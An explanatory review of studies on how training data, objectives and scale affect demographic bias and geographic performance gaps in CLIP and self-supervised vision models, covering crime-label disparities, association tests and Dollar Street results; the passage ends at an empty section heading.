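The source of CLIP's training data strongly affects which groups the model treats worst, but none of the sources researchers have compared is best for every group. More data of the same kind can help CLIP recognise uncommon objects and places, but it does little to weaken stereotypes. Keeping only English captions raises scores on standard benchmarks while widening the gap between rich and poor households.

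### OpenAI's data compared with LAION's

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP at two matched sizes, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. Both use the same contrastive loss but different training data. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million private image–text pairs. The OpenCLIP models were trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B, public collections of about 400 million and 2 billion pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

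The test images were portraits from FairFace and pictures from PATA, a dataset that shows people in scenes such as offices. Al Sahili and colleagues counted how often each model chose a harmful caption. The captions covered crime and two kinds of personality trait: communion (warmth towards others) and agency (assertiveness). Their measure of disparity, Max Skew, compares the shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of two groups that receive a harmful caption:

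$$S_{A,B} = \max\left(\frac{|p_A-p_B|}{p_B},\ \frac{|p_A-p_B|}{p_A}\right) = \frac{\max(p_A,p_B)}{\min(p_A,p_B)} - 1$$

If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the skew is 0.5, because the first rate is 50% higher than the second. For race, the published score is an average over all pairs of groups. The table gives the skew for crime-related captions, which had the largest disparities.

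| Model | Training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400M | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400M | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
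| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

The effect of encoder size depended on the data. With OpenAI's data, the larger encoder had much less gender skew on both image sets, while its race skew was higher on FairFace and lower on PATA. With LAION-400M, the larger encoder had more gender and race skew on both image sets. The encoders differ in more than size, since the larger one, ViT-L/14, also cuts images into smaller patches and received higher-resolution images in this test.

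Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised the skew in six of eight comparisons. But the larger encoder's gender skew on PATA fell from 3.10 to 1.24, although Al Sahili and colleagues described the effect of the larger dataset as uniformly harmful. OpenAI released no model trained on a larger version of its dataset, so these results show the effect of scale only for LAION.

With 400 million pairs from each source, training on LAION instead of OpenAI's data raised gender skew in three of four comparisons and lowered race skew in three of four. For ViT-L/14 on FairFace, gender skew rose from 0.23 to 2.18 and race skew fell from 5.28 to 2.76. Al Sahili and colleagues describe the opposite trade-off in their abstract, with LAION improving gender fairness, but this contradicts the numbers in their own table.

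Max Skew is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when a label is rare. It also doesn't measure how common a label is, since rates of 4% and 1% give the same skew of 3 as rates of 80% and 20%. OpenCLIP's LAION-trained ViT-L/14 models distributed crime labels less evenly between men and women than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did, but they gave those labels to only 3% of FairFace portraits, compared with 13% for OpenAI's model. Captions suggesting a lack of warmth were much more common, reaching 62% of FairFace portraits for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but their skew never exceeded 0.84.

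Al Sahili and colleagues also tried three debiasing methods that change only the text side of CLIP, and concluded that the best method depends on the data source. They applied only one of the three, Bias Prompts, to OpenAI's models, so the comparison between sources is incomplete. Still, a method that reduced skew in one model could increase it in another. On FairFace, Bias Prompts cut gender skew in crime labels from 1.19 to 0.11 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 but raised it from 0.23 to 1.09 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. For the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, it cut gender skew from 2.18 to 0.12 but raised race skew from 2.76 to 4.31. On the same model, SANER, another of the three, cut race skew to 1.85 but raised gender skew to 2.84.

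### A regression over 131 released models

Six models are too few to separate the effects of data, size and architecture. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, measured 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They used embedding association tests, which adapt a psychological test of implicit attitudes. Each test takes two sets of targets, $X$ and $Y$ (such as European American and African American people), and two sets of attributes, $A$ and $B$ (pleasant and unpleasant things). For each target $w$, the test calculates how much closer its embedding lies to the pleasant set than to the unpleasant one:

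$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two target groups, divided by the standard deviation over all targets:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

A positive $d$ means that the model associates the first group more strongly with pleasant things. There were 26 tests, covering race, gender, age and two comparisons with no people in them: flowers against insects, and musical instruments against weapons. Ghate and colleagues then fitted a regression to the 3,406 effect sizes:

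$$d_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(\text{parameters}) + \beta_2\,\text{architecture} + \beta_3\,\text{dataset} + \beta_4\log(\text{dataset size}) + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $u_j$ stands for adjustments specific to each type of test. Only the dataset coefficients were statistically significant. They measure how much each dataset's average effect size differs from that of CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs whose creators replaced people's names with the word "person". DFN, a dataset that a neural network had filtered for quality, had the largest coefficient (0.608), followed by CommonPool (0.399), DataComp (0.360), OpenAI's data (0.351) and LAION (0.333). For comparison, the standard deviation of all the effect sizes was about 0.77.

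Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of people throughout that dataset. They found that men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with crime-related and negative content. A linear fit based on how often each gender appeared with particular categories in the captions explained 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP models trained on the data. This doesn't prove that changing these co-occurrences would change the bias. Researchers can test that only by balancing the data and retraining the model.

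Ghate and colleagues concluded that filtering for quality is associated with more bias. The DFN result supports this, but the rest of the ranking is less clear. The main DataComp dataset is a heavily filtered subset of CommonPool, yet its coefficient is slightly lower than CommonPool's.

A larger problem is that this regression counts harmless associations as bias. It gives each dataset one coefficient for all the tests, so a high value could reflect a model associating flowers with pleasantness much more strongly than insects. Only five of the 26 tests use images alone. The others involve the text encoder, which people discard when they use CLIP as an image backbone.

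The reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 between bias and performance on 35 downstream tasks have the same weakness. In the tests about flowers and instruments, the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. In the tests about people, the only significant positive correlation was 0.35, for race in image-only tests. The gender correlations were negative, at −0.51 for images of people paired with words and −0.27 for text alone. A positive effect size in the gender tests means that women are closer to pleasant things, so better-performing models tended to associate pleasantness more with men than weaker models did.

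A regression over released models can show that a model's dataset helps predict its test results after allowing for size and architecture, but not that the dataset caused them. Laboratories choose data, batch size and training length together, and some datasets, including CC12M and OpenAI's, exist in only one size. The 26 results for each model also aren't independent, and the regression has no term for the individual model, so its estimates look more certain than they are. The regression found no significant effect of architecture, but only 17 of the 131 models used convolutional image encoders, so architecture may still matter.

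### Who receives the label "criminal"?

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian et al., 2024) held the architecture fixed and compared OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B. It used portraits of 597 people who had reported their own race and gender, all wearing the same grey T-shirt. Each model assigned each portrait one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

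Birhane and colleagues reported that non-human labels became less common with more data, but their rates were already close to zero in the models trained on LAION-400M, so they could not fall much. The rate of the "criminal" label changed much more. The table shows the percentage of Black and White men who received that label, with the gap and ratio calculated from those percentages.

| Architecture | Dataset | Black men | White men | Gap in points | Ratio |
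|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 89.0 | 62.6 | 26.4 | 1.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 49.5 | 26.9 | 22.6 | 1.84 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 99.5 | 89.3 | 10.2 | 1.11 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 79.6 | 33.3 | 46.2 | 2.39 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 12.4 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 1.53 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 77.4 | 61.3 | 16.1 | 1.26 |

With more data, the large model, ViT-L/14, applied the label "criminal" much more often, while the two smaller models applied it less often. The largest increase with ViT-L/14 was for Latino men, from 1.9% to 71.2%. With ViT-B/32, the label became rarer in both groups, but the gap between them grew from 10 to 46 percentage points. With ViT-L/14, the gap in percentage points also grew, but the ratio fell, so the change would appear as an improvement on a ratio measure such as Max Skew.

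For Black men, ViT-L/14 mostly replaced one crime-related label with another, as "criminal" rose by about 63 points and "suspicious person" fell by about 65. For White women, "criminal" and "suspicious person" instead replaced "human being", which fell by 56 points.

Each combination of race and gender has only about 50 to 100 people, and the labels are an artificial choice. Birhane and colleagues warned that using a synonym for "human being" or a different sentence template could reverse the results. The contrast with *Data Matters Most* shows how much the list of captions matters. In that paper, OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 gave crime labels to about 3% of FairFace portraits when trained on either LAION dataset.

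*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) provides a cleaner comparison of data sources because its benchmark fixes the model, training code and amount of computation, so that only the training set varies. The researchers tested two ViT-L/14 models on FairFace. One was trained on a filtered part of CommonPool, their collection of 12.8 billion image–text pairs from the web, and the other on CommonPool data together with four outside datasets.

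| Percentage given a crime-related label | Filtered CommonPool | With four outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| White | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Indian | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| East Asian | 8.6 | 30.9 |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates hardly changed, at 19.9 points for the first model and 18.5 for the second, but White people had the highest rate with the first model and the lowest with the second. A developer who looked only at the size of the gap would also miss that the rate for Southeast Asian people rose almost fivefold.

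One possible cause is face blurring, which Gadre and colleagues applied to CommonPool but not to the outside datasets. The list of labels may also have contributed, because it included descriptions such as "black woman" and "indian man", which could have drawn predictions away from the crime labels more for some groups than for others.

### Objects that captions rarely mention

Blind and partially sighted people photograph things that rarely appear in web images. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues tested zero-shot classification by 25 CLIP models on their photographs. Accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower than on web images. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for a very large model trained on LAION-2B to 22.8 points for a ViT-B/32 trained on a smaller dataset.

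Part of the problem was that the models recognised disability objects, such as guide canes and Braille displays, less often than ordinary ones, even when each object appeared alone. The deficit was 17.1 points for objects shown alone and 25.1 points in realistic cluttered scenes, where the models recognised 50.9% of ordinary objects but only 25.8% of disability objects. Blur and poor lighting also reduced accuracy, but in most cases they affected disability objects no more than ordinary ones.

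Massiceti and colleagues then searched the captions of LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B for the names of these objects and their synonyms. After adjusting for the number of synonyms, they found disability objects 16 to 17 times less often than ordinary ones in all three datasets. LAION-2B had seven times as many noun phrases about physical objects as LAION-400M, but less than four times as many distinct ones. Accuracy on both kinds of object generally rose with the amount of training data, but the gap between them stayed roughly constant.

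Blind users often describe how objects feel, but CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate when a prompt gave an object's colour instead of its material. The captions mentioned colours about four times as often as materials.

Much of the zero-shot gap may come from object names rather than image embeddings. When Massiceti and colleagues replaced the text prompts with five example images of each object, accuracy on objects shown alone rose to 86.2% for disability objects and 88.3% for ordinary ones, and the gap fell from 17.1 points to 2.1. CLIP's image encoder could therefore distinguish a guide cane from other objects even when the text encoder didn't match it to the words "guide cane".

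This remedy was much weaker in cluttered scenes, where a 14.6-point gap remained, and more examples did not close it. The remedy also depended on large-scale pre-training. With example images, the gap for models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million pairs was nine to ten times as large as for models pre-trained on over a billion.

### What an English-only filter removes

Many image–text datasets include only pairs with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this choice by training SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, a large Google dataset of web images and text. The first version had only the pairs with English captions, the second had pairs in all languages, and the third had the same images as the second, with every caption translated into English. Each model had the same architecture and processed 10 billion pairs. Pouget and colleagues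 trained three models per version with different random seeds to distinguish the effect of the data from chance.

On Dollar Street, the English-only model classified 29.9% of images correctly in the lowest income group and 62.4% in the highest, a gap of 32.5 points. With the translated worldwide data, the gap fell to 27.4 points and average accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.0%. Accuracy rose for images from regions such as Africa and South America but fell for images from North America and Europe, so the regional gap narrowed partly because the best-served regions did worse.

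Translation mattered for these zero-shot results. Worldwide data with untranslated captions raised average Dollar Street accuracy by only 0.3 points over English-only data, which is within the margin of error. The test prompts were in English, so a model that learned an object from Hindi captions might not connect it with its English name.

But the image encoders also differed. Pouget and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the country where a GeoDE photograph was taken, using up to 25 examples per country. Accuracy was 23.2% for the English-only model, 37.1% with worldwide data and 36.5% with the translated version. Filtering for English had therefore removed information from the image embeddings themselves, whereas translation made little difference.

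Filtering for English captions improves performance on standard benchmarks such as ImageNet, where the English-only model scored 2.1 points higher than the model trained on translated worldwide data. However, the English-only model did worse on landmarks from around the world. Pouget and colleagues looked for a compromise by switching datasets during training or mixing them throughout.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | World landmarks accuracy |
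|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Worldwide, translated | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| Worldwide for five-sixths of training, then English | 70.3% | 45.9% |
| English for five-sixths of training, then worldwide | 68.5% | 46.2% |
| Mixed throughout, five parts English to one part worldwide | 70.3% | 46.4% |
| Mixed throughout in equal parts | 69.7% | 48.3% |

Fine-tuning a worldwide pre-trained model on English data recovered almost all the lost ImageNet accuracy and kept about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. Mixing worldwide and English data did at least as well but requires training a new model from the start, whereas a developer can fine-tune an existing one. The retained gain was measured on landmarks, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement for low-income households would remain after English fine-tuning.

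Filters that don't explicitly select by language can have a similar effect. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption matches its image and discard the low-scoring pairs. Gadre and colleagues found that the highest-scoring pairs were more often in English. They also found that their more accurate models had larger gaps between income groups on Dollar Street, though not between regions on GeoDE.

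Google DeepMind's *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) found the same conflict at a much larger scale. Filtering with CLIP reduced the cultural diversity of web data, and larger datasets did not remove this loss. Better filters may not solve the problem on their own. Pouget and colleagues removed about 60% of the pairs with a quality filter trained on worldwide data, and the English-only model still did worse on Dollar Street, GeoDE and landmarks.

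### Why do studies disagree about scale?

More LAION data mostly increased skew in *Data Matters Most*, but it had the opposite effect in a test of occupation recognition. In *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, Lui, Chia and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of people in five occupations and edited each into four versions that differed in the person's perceived race. For each set of four, they calculated the standard deviation of the probability that a model gives to the correct occupation. Their fairness score is 1 minus the median of these standard deviations, so a score of 1 means that perceived race typically made no difference.

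| Training data | Fairness score, ViT-B/32 | Fairness score, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.835 | 0.862 |
| LAION-2B | 0.849 | 0.908 |
| OpenAI, 400M | 0.884 | 0.903 |

Models trained on LAION-2B scored higher than those trained on LAION-400M at both encoder sizes, and the larger encoder scored higher with every dataset. Lui and colleagues chose difficult alternatives, such as "physician assistant" for a doctor, because all the models scored above 0.98 on an easier list.

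Differences in measurement probably explain much of this disagreement, since all three LAION comparisons used released OpenCLIP models of the same types. A model can become better at recognising doctors of every race while assigning crime labels less evenly. The occupation test has correct answers, which more data can help a model find. A portrait of a stranger in a grey T-shirt gives no evidence of crime, so whether a model picks "criminal" depends on its learned associations and the available captions.

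The effect of encoder size also depends on the test. The larger encoder did better in all three pairs in the occupation test, but had more race skew in crime labels with both LAION datasets. On photographs by blind users, larger models had a smaller overall deficit but about the same gap between disability objects and ordinary ones. The 131-model regression found no significant effect of size, but it combined these results into one effect, which is misleading.

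The LAION comparisons also can't isolate the effect of dataset size, whichever measure is used, because the filtering and the amount of training differed too. LAION-2B includes pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.28, whereas the threshold for LAION-400M was 0.30. The LAION-2B models that Birhane and colleagues tested also processed over 30 billion pairs during training, counting repeats, compared with about 13 billion for the LAION-400M models.

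Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by collecting 100 billion pairs without quality or language filtering, drawing random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion, and training models for the same number of steps on all three datasets. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs reduced the differences in accuracy between income groups and between regions, but had no effect on representation bias or association bias, as measured for gender and occupation.

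Recognition improved much more for where photographs came from than for the objects in them. A ViT-L/16's accuracy at identifying the origin of Dollar Street photographs rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. For the largest model, the error rate in naming objects fell from 48.6% to 47.4% on Dollar Street and from 4.9% to 4.8% on GeoDE.

Random sampling could explain why more data affects recognition and stereotypes differently. If 80% of the pilots in 10 billion pairs are men, about 80% will be men in 100 billion pairs from the same source, so the association stays the same. But a type of stove that appears in 100 pictures in the smaller set will appear in about 1,000 in the larger one, so the model has more examples to learn from. The number of pictures of ordinary stoves also grows tenfold, which may be why the gap for disability objects persisted even as accuracy on them improved.

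## What do images, training objective and architecture change in models trained without text?

In models trained on images alone, the amount of training data has the clearest effect on group gaps. Whether the images come from Instagram or ImageNet matters less on most tests, at least when researchers use similar numbers of each. The training objective affects which social associations a model learns, but so do details as small as the patch size. Larger networks have smaller gaps between women's and men's faces, but not between regions. The evidence about architecture is weakest, because researchers usually changed the architecture together with the images or the objective.

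### Instagram images compared with ImageNet

Two studies from Meta compared SEER, a family of convolutional networks trained on random public Instagram images, with models trained on ImageNet. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) trained the 10-billion-parameter model that appears as SEERv2 in the Dollar Street results above. They did not filter its billion training images by content, but they excluded images from the European Union to comply with EU privacy law. The other study, *Fairness Indicators*, tested SEER models of up to 700 million parameters and varied the number of training images.

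SEER's training method, SwAV, is closely related to DINO. The network turns two altered views of an image, $s$ and $t$, into embeddings $z_s$ and $z_t$. The program compares each embedding with a set of learned vectors $c_k$, called prototypes, and produces a code, $q_s$ or $q_t$, which records how strongly the view belongs to each prototype. The network then learns to predict each view's code from the other view:

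$$L_{\text{SwAV}} = \ell(z_t, q_s) + \ell(z_s, q_t), \qquad \ell(z,q) = -\sum_k q^{(k)}\log\frac{e^{z\cdot c_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k'} e^{z\cdot c_{k'}/\tau}}$$

DINO's loss has the same cross-entropy form, but its targets come from a separate teacher network.

One test uses embeddings directly, with no classifier. For each of about 3,000 faces from Casual Conversations, it finds the most similar face in another dataset, UTKFace, and checks whether the two have the same gender label. The table shows the percentage of faces for which the labels matched. The first three models have the same 700-million-parameter architecture.

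| Model | Women, darker skin | Women, lighter skin | Men, darker skin | Men, lighter skin | Group gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 58.2 | 75.1 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 34.5 |
| SwAV, ImageNet | 50.3 | 71.6 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 43.4 |
| SEER 700M, Instagram | 78.2 | 93.7 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 19.3 |
| SEER 10B, Instagram | 90.3 | 96.8 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 6.5 |

SwAV and the smaller SEER model differ mainly in their training images, so the images probably explain most of the difference in their results. Goyal and colleagues credited the diversity of Instagram, but SEER also had almost 800 times as many images as SwAV, which was trained on ImageNet. In *Fairness Indicators*, they separated the two explanations by training SEER on 1 million, 32 million and 1 billion Instagram images. With 1 million, roughly the size of ImageNet, SEER did no better than SwAV. Its scores rose sharply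 at 32 million and hardly changed after that. Instagram images therefore had no advantage over about the same number of ImageNet images, although we can't tell from this study whether 32 million ImageNet-style photographs would have worked as well as 32 million from Instagram.

*Fairness Indicators* also included a model trained to predict the hashtags of 3.6 billion Instagram images. The gap between men and women was 11 points for this model and 25 for the supervised ImageNet model. SEER, which was trained on fewer images and no hashtags, had smaller disparities than the hashtag model. However, the hashtag model's developers had kept only images whose hashtags matched English nouns, so the text affected the choice of images as well as the labels.

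The effect of removing labels from ImageNet training is less clear. When only the nearest face counted, the gap between men and women was 24 points for the supervised model and 31 for SwAV. In *Fairness Indicators*, which counted the 10 or 50 nearest faces, the supervised model had the larger gap, at 25 points compared with 20 for SwAV.

UTKFace is unbalanced by skin tone, which may lower the scores for women with darker skin. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest SEER model reached 90.3% for these women with the same database. A high score also means that the embeddings separate people by apparent gender, which makes gender easier for a classifier to use. A model with a small gap on this test can therefore still show strong stereotypes about occupations.

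### Harmful labels

The benefit of training on Instagram images is less clear in the harmful-label test. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on labelled ImageNet images and ran them on faces from Casual Conversations. The supervised ImageNet model gave harmful animal labels to 6.0% of women with lighter skin and to about 2% of each of the other three gender and skin-tone groups. SwAV, which was trained on the same images and has the same architecture, gave them to at most 0.3% of any group. The highest rate for any group was 0.7% with the smaller SEER model and 0.2% with the largest.

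Changing the training method thus removed most of the harmful labels even without Instagram images. *Fairness Indicators* found a similar pattern in everyday scenes, where SwAV trained on ImageNet had the lowest rate of harmful labels and the Instagram models were among the worst. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the content of the images might matter more than their number for self-supervised models on this test.

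Some of the rates are based on very few photographs. The smaller SEER model gave harmful animal labels to 3.2% of people over 70, which was two of about 62 people.

A group gap can mislead because it can widen even when every group receives more correct labels. The largest SEER model gave a "human" label to more people in every group than the supervised ImageNet model did, and the rate for the worst-served group rose from 17.5% to 57.2%. Yet the group gap grew from 19.9 to 35.8 points because the rates for women increased more. The gap also depends on how the classifier is trained. When Oquab and colleagues froze the same SEER backbone and trained only a linear classifier, the gap was 16.8 points, about half the gap after fine-tuning the whole network.

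### Instagram and the geographic gap

On Dollar Street, SEER was more accurate than the supervised ImageNet model for every income group and region. The table compares the two models with the same architecture, using the household averages described earlier.

| Model | Low income | High income | Gap in points | Africa | Europe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 48.3 | 77.9 | 29.6 | 54.2 | 76.2 | 22.0 |
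| SEER 700M, Instagram | 59.5 | 86.0 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 84.6 | 18.6 |

Goyal and colleagues emphasised that SEER's accuracy was 23% higher than the ImageNet model's for low-income households and 10% higher for high-income ones. These are relative increases, which look larger when the starting score is low. SEER reduced errors by only 22% on low-income photographs, compared with 37% on high-income ones, even though low-income households gained more correct answers.

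The number of images mattered here as well. In *Fairness Indicators*, a self-supervised model trained on ImageNet did better than SEER trained on 1 million Instagram images. SEER improved greatly between 32 million and 1 billion images, whereas its face-retrieval scores had levelled off at 32 million. This may be because any large collection of photographs contains many men and women, but only a very large one contains enough examples of unusual household objects to learn from.

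Both studies attributed SEER's results partly to the geographic diversity of its images. Goyal and colleagues found images from 192 countries in a sample of 10 million. But SEER scored highest in Europe, although its training data excluded the EU. Dollar Street's lack of low-income European households probably explains part of this result. The classifier may also contribute, because the researchers fine-tuned each network on 127,000 ImageNet images, and ImageNet consists mostly of pictures from Western countries. Even a network pre-trained on images of many kinds of stove can learn a narrow meaning of "stove" during fine-tuning.

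### How DINOv2 chose its images

Oquab and colleagues took the opposite approach to SEER. They argued that uncurated data usually lowers feature quality, and built a procedure that selects web images by their similarity to existing datasets.

1. The researchers collected 1.2 billion images from web pages, then removed near-duplicates and images too similar to those in their test sets. This left 744 million.
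2. A ViT computed an embedding for each image. This network had itself learned from ImageNet-22k, the full ImageNet collection of 14.2 million images, which other papers call ImageNet-21k.
3. For each picture in a large reference dataset, the program retrieved the web images with the most similar embeddings. It took 4 for each picture in ImageNet-22k and 32 for each picture in the standard ImageNet training set.
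4. For small reference datasets, such as collections of cars or food, the program sorted the web images into 100,000 clusters. It drew 10,000 images from each cluster that matched more than three reference pictures, up to a million per dataset.

About 112 million of DINOv2's 142 million training images, or 79%, are either ImageNet pictures or web images retrieved for their similarity to one. ImageNet also shaped the network used to measure similarity. If most stoves in ImageNet are gas cookers in Western kitchens, the procedure will retrieve more gas cookers and few open cooking fires. Meta conceded that DINOv2 may have inherited ImageNet's biases, but also suggested that selecting images by appearance could help avoid biases from search engines or text.

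Despite this, DINOv2's gaps on Dollar Street were smaller than those of the largest SEER model, by 3.8 points for income and 4.0 for region. DINOv2 was trained on about a seventh as many images and had about a ninth as many parameters. A smaller gap therefore does not require a random worldwide sample of images.

Differences other than curation could explain the narrower gap. DINOv2 is a ViT with a different objective from SEER's, and it trained on about 1.9 billion images, counting repeats, whereas SEER trained on each of its billion images roughly once. The Dollar Street protocol also favours DINOv2, because it uses ImageNet classes and most of DINOv2's training images resemble ImageNet.

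Oquab and colleagues compared curated and uncurated images in a controlled experiment, but measured only accuracy. They trained the same ViT on the curated set and on 142 million random images from the same web source, for the same number of steps. Curation raised accuracy from 83.3% to 85.8% on ImageNet and from 68.0% to 82.3% on iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of plant and animal species. The gain was only 0.4 points on Places205, a dataset of scenes, and the uncurated model did better on one scene segmentation test. Dollar Street's photographs of homes may have more in common with these scenes than with species, so the benefit there could be small. Measuring group gaps in these two models would test this.

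### How the image embedding association test works

Researchers have studied the effect of the training objective by comparing models trained on the same images with different methods. They mainly use the image embedding association test (iEAT), the image-only form of the tests that Ghate and colleagues used on CLIP. The effect size $d$ is again the difference between two groups' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation. In a test of gender and careers, an image's score $s$ is its average similarity to pictures of careers minus its average similarity to pictures of families.

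Suppose two photographs of men have $s$ values of 0.06 and 0.04, and two of women have 0.02 and 0.00. The means differ by 0.04 and the standard deviation is about 0.022, so $d$ is about 1.8. The maximum for groups of equal size is 2, so this is a very strong association even though the similarities differ by only a few hundredths. A large $d$ shows that the groups differ consistently, but the difference may be too small to affect a classifier.

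A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the result. It reassigns the images to the two groups and computes $p$, the share of assignments, including the original, with a difference at least as large as the original's. The example has six possible assignments, and only the original gives a difference that large, so $p = 1/6$. Some concepts in the iEAT dataset have only three images. Two groups of three allow just 20 assignments, so $p$ can't be below $1/20 = 0.05$.

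### Different objectives on the same images

*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) applied 39 of these tests to 11 self-supervised ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet. Some models were trained on geometric tasks, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated. Others were trained by clustering images or by contrastive methods, which train a network to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same picture.

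At a threshold of $p < 0.01$, the rotation model showed no biases and one of the clustering models showed two, while the contrastive models showed 8 to 12. A permutation test comparing five contrastive models with five others gave $p = 0.045$. The number of biases did not simply follow accuracy, since a model trained to predict the relative position of two image patches was among the least accurate but had one of the highest counts. Sirotkin and colleagues suggested that contrastive training strengthens accidental visual similarities between a group and an idea.

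Besides their training methods, these models differed in training length (70 to 440 passes over ImageNet) and batch size (256 to 4,096 images). DINO was not included, and the closest method was probably BYOL, which also trains a network to match another network's output without using mismatched pairs. BYOL showed more biases than an ordinary supervised ResNet-50.

A more serious problem is that untrained networks also appeared biased. Sirotkin and colleagues found 13 social biases in a ResNet-50 with random weights, which can't have learned any stereotypes. When they shuffled the pixels in the images of the target concepts, destroying the shapes and most textures, 11 of the 13 biases remained. The likely cause is brightness, since pictures chosen to represent "pleasant" tend to be brighter than those for "unpleasant", just as photographs of light skin are brighter than those of dark skin.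 Some associations in trained models may have the same cause.

*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) compared six ViTs on 15 iEAT tests. Three (DINO, MoCo and MSN) learned by matching different views of an image, which the paper calls a discriminative objective. The others (BEiT, iGPT and MAE) learned by predicting missing parts of images, a generative objective. The discriminative models showed fewer significant biases at every threshold.

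The discriminative and generative models differ modestly in the strength of their associations. The mean absolute value of $d$ is 0.61 to 0.64 for the discriminative models and 0.68 to 0.78 for the generative ones. Brinkmann and colleagues took embeddings from whichever layer gave each model its best accuracy, often a middle layer for generative models, so the difference could reflect layer depth as well as training objective.

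Their most surprising finding was that models trained on the same dataset can have opposite biases. The table shows effect sizes for the four models trained on the standard ImageNet set. The paper lists the larger ImageNet-21k as the training data for DINO, MSN and MAE, but Oquab and colleagues list the standard set for all three methods.

| Association that gives a positive score | DINO | MSN | MoCo | MAE |
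|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| Thin people as more pleasant than fat people | 1.24 | 1.64 | 0.64 | 1.75 |
| Other people as more pleasant than Arab Muslims | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 0.55 |
| European Americans as more pleasant than Native Americans | 0.84 | 0.60 | −0.66 | −1.15 |
| European Americans as more pleasant than African Americans | 0.49 | −0.78 | 1.10 | −0.81 |
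| Light skin as more pleasant than dark skin | −0.13 | −1.09 | −0.11 | 0.96 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | −0.88 | 0.18 | 0.77 | −1.30 |

The first three associations have the same direction in every model, which suggests that they come from the training images or the test pictures. The other four change direction between models. Brinkmann and colleagues gave MAE and MoCo on the Native American test as an example, but their table shows negative scores for both. DINO and MAE do have scores with opposite signs on that test.

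Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that the training objective is a significant cause of bias, but some of their scores also change sign when the objective stays the same. They tested two versions of DINO that differ only in patch size. On a test of whether European Americans seem more "American" than Asian Americans, the score was −0.86 with 16-pixel patches and 0.32 with 8-pixel patches. The score for modern weapons changed from −0.77 to 0.41. The average strength over all 15 tests was 0.61 for both versions. A single reversed score is therefore weak evidence about the objective, especially when each method is represented by one trained model.

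Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the objective fixed. They used an image generator to change the apparent gender of people in ImageNet pictures, producing 159,393 altered pictures, then trained MoCo and MAE from scratch with and without them. The gender effect size fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for MoCo but rose from 0.50 to 0.55 for MAE. MAE's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a simple classification test, also dropped by almost 12 points. The rise in MAE's bias is small enough to be due to chance, but the added pictures did not help both models equally.

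### Size and architecture

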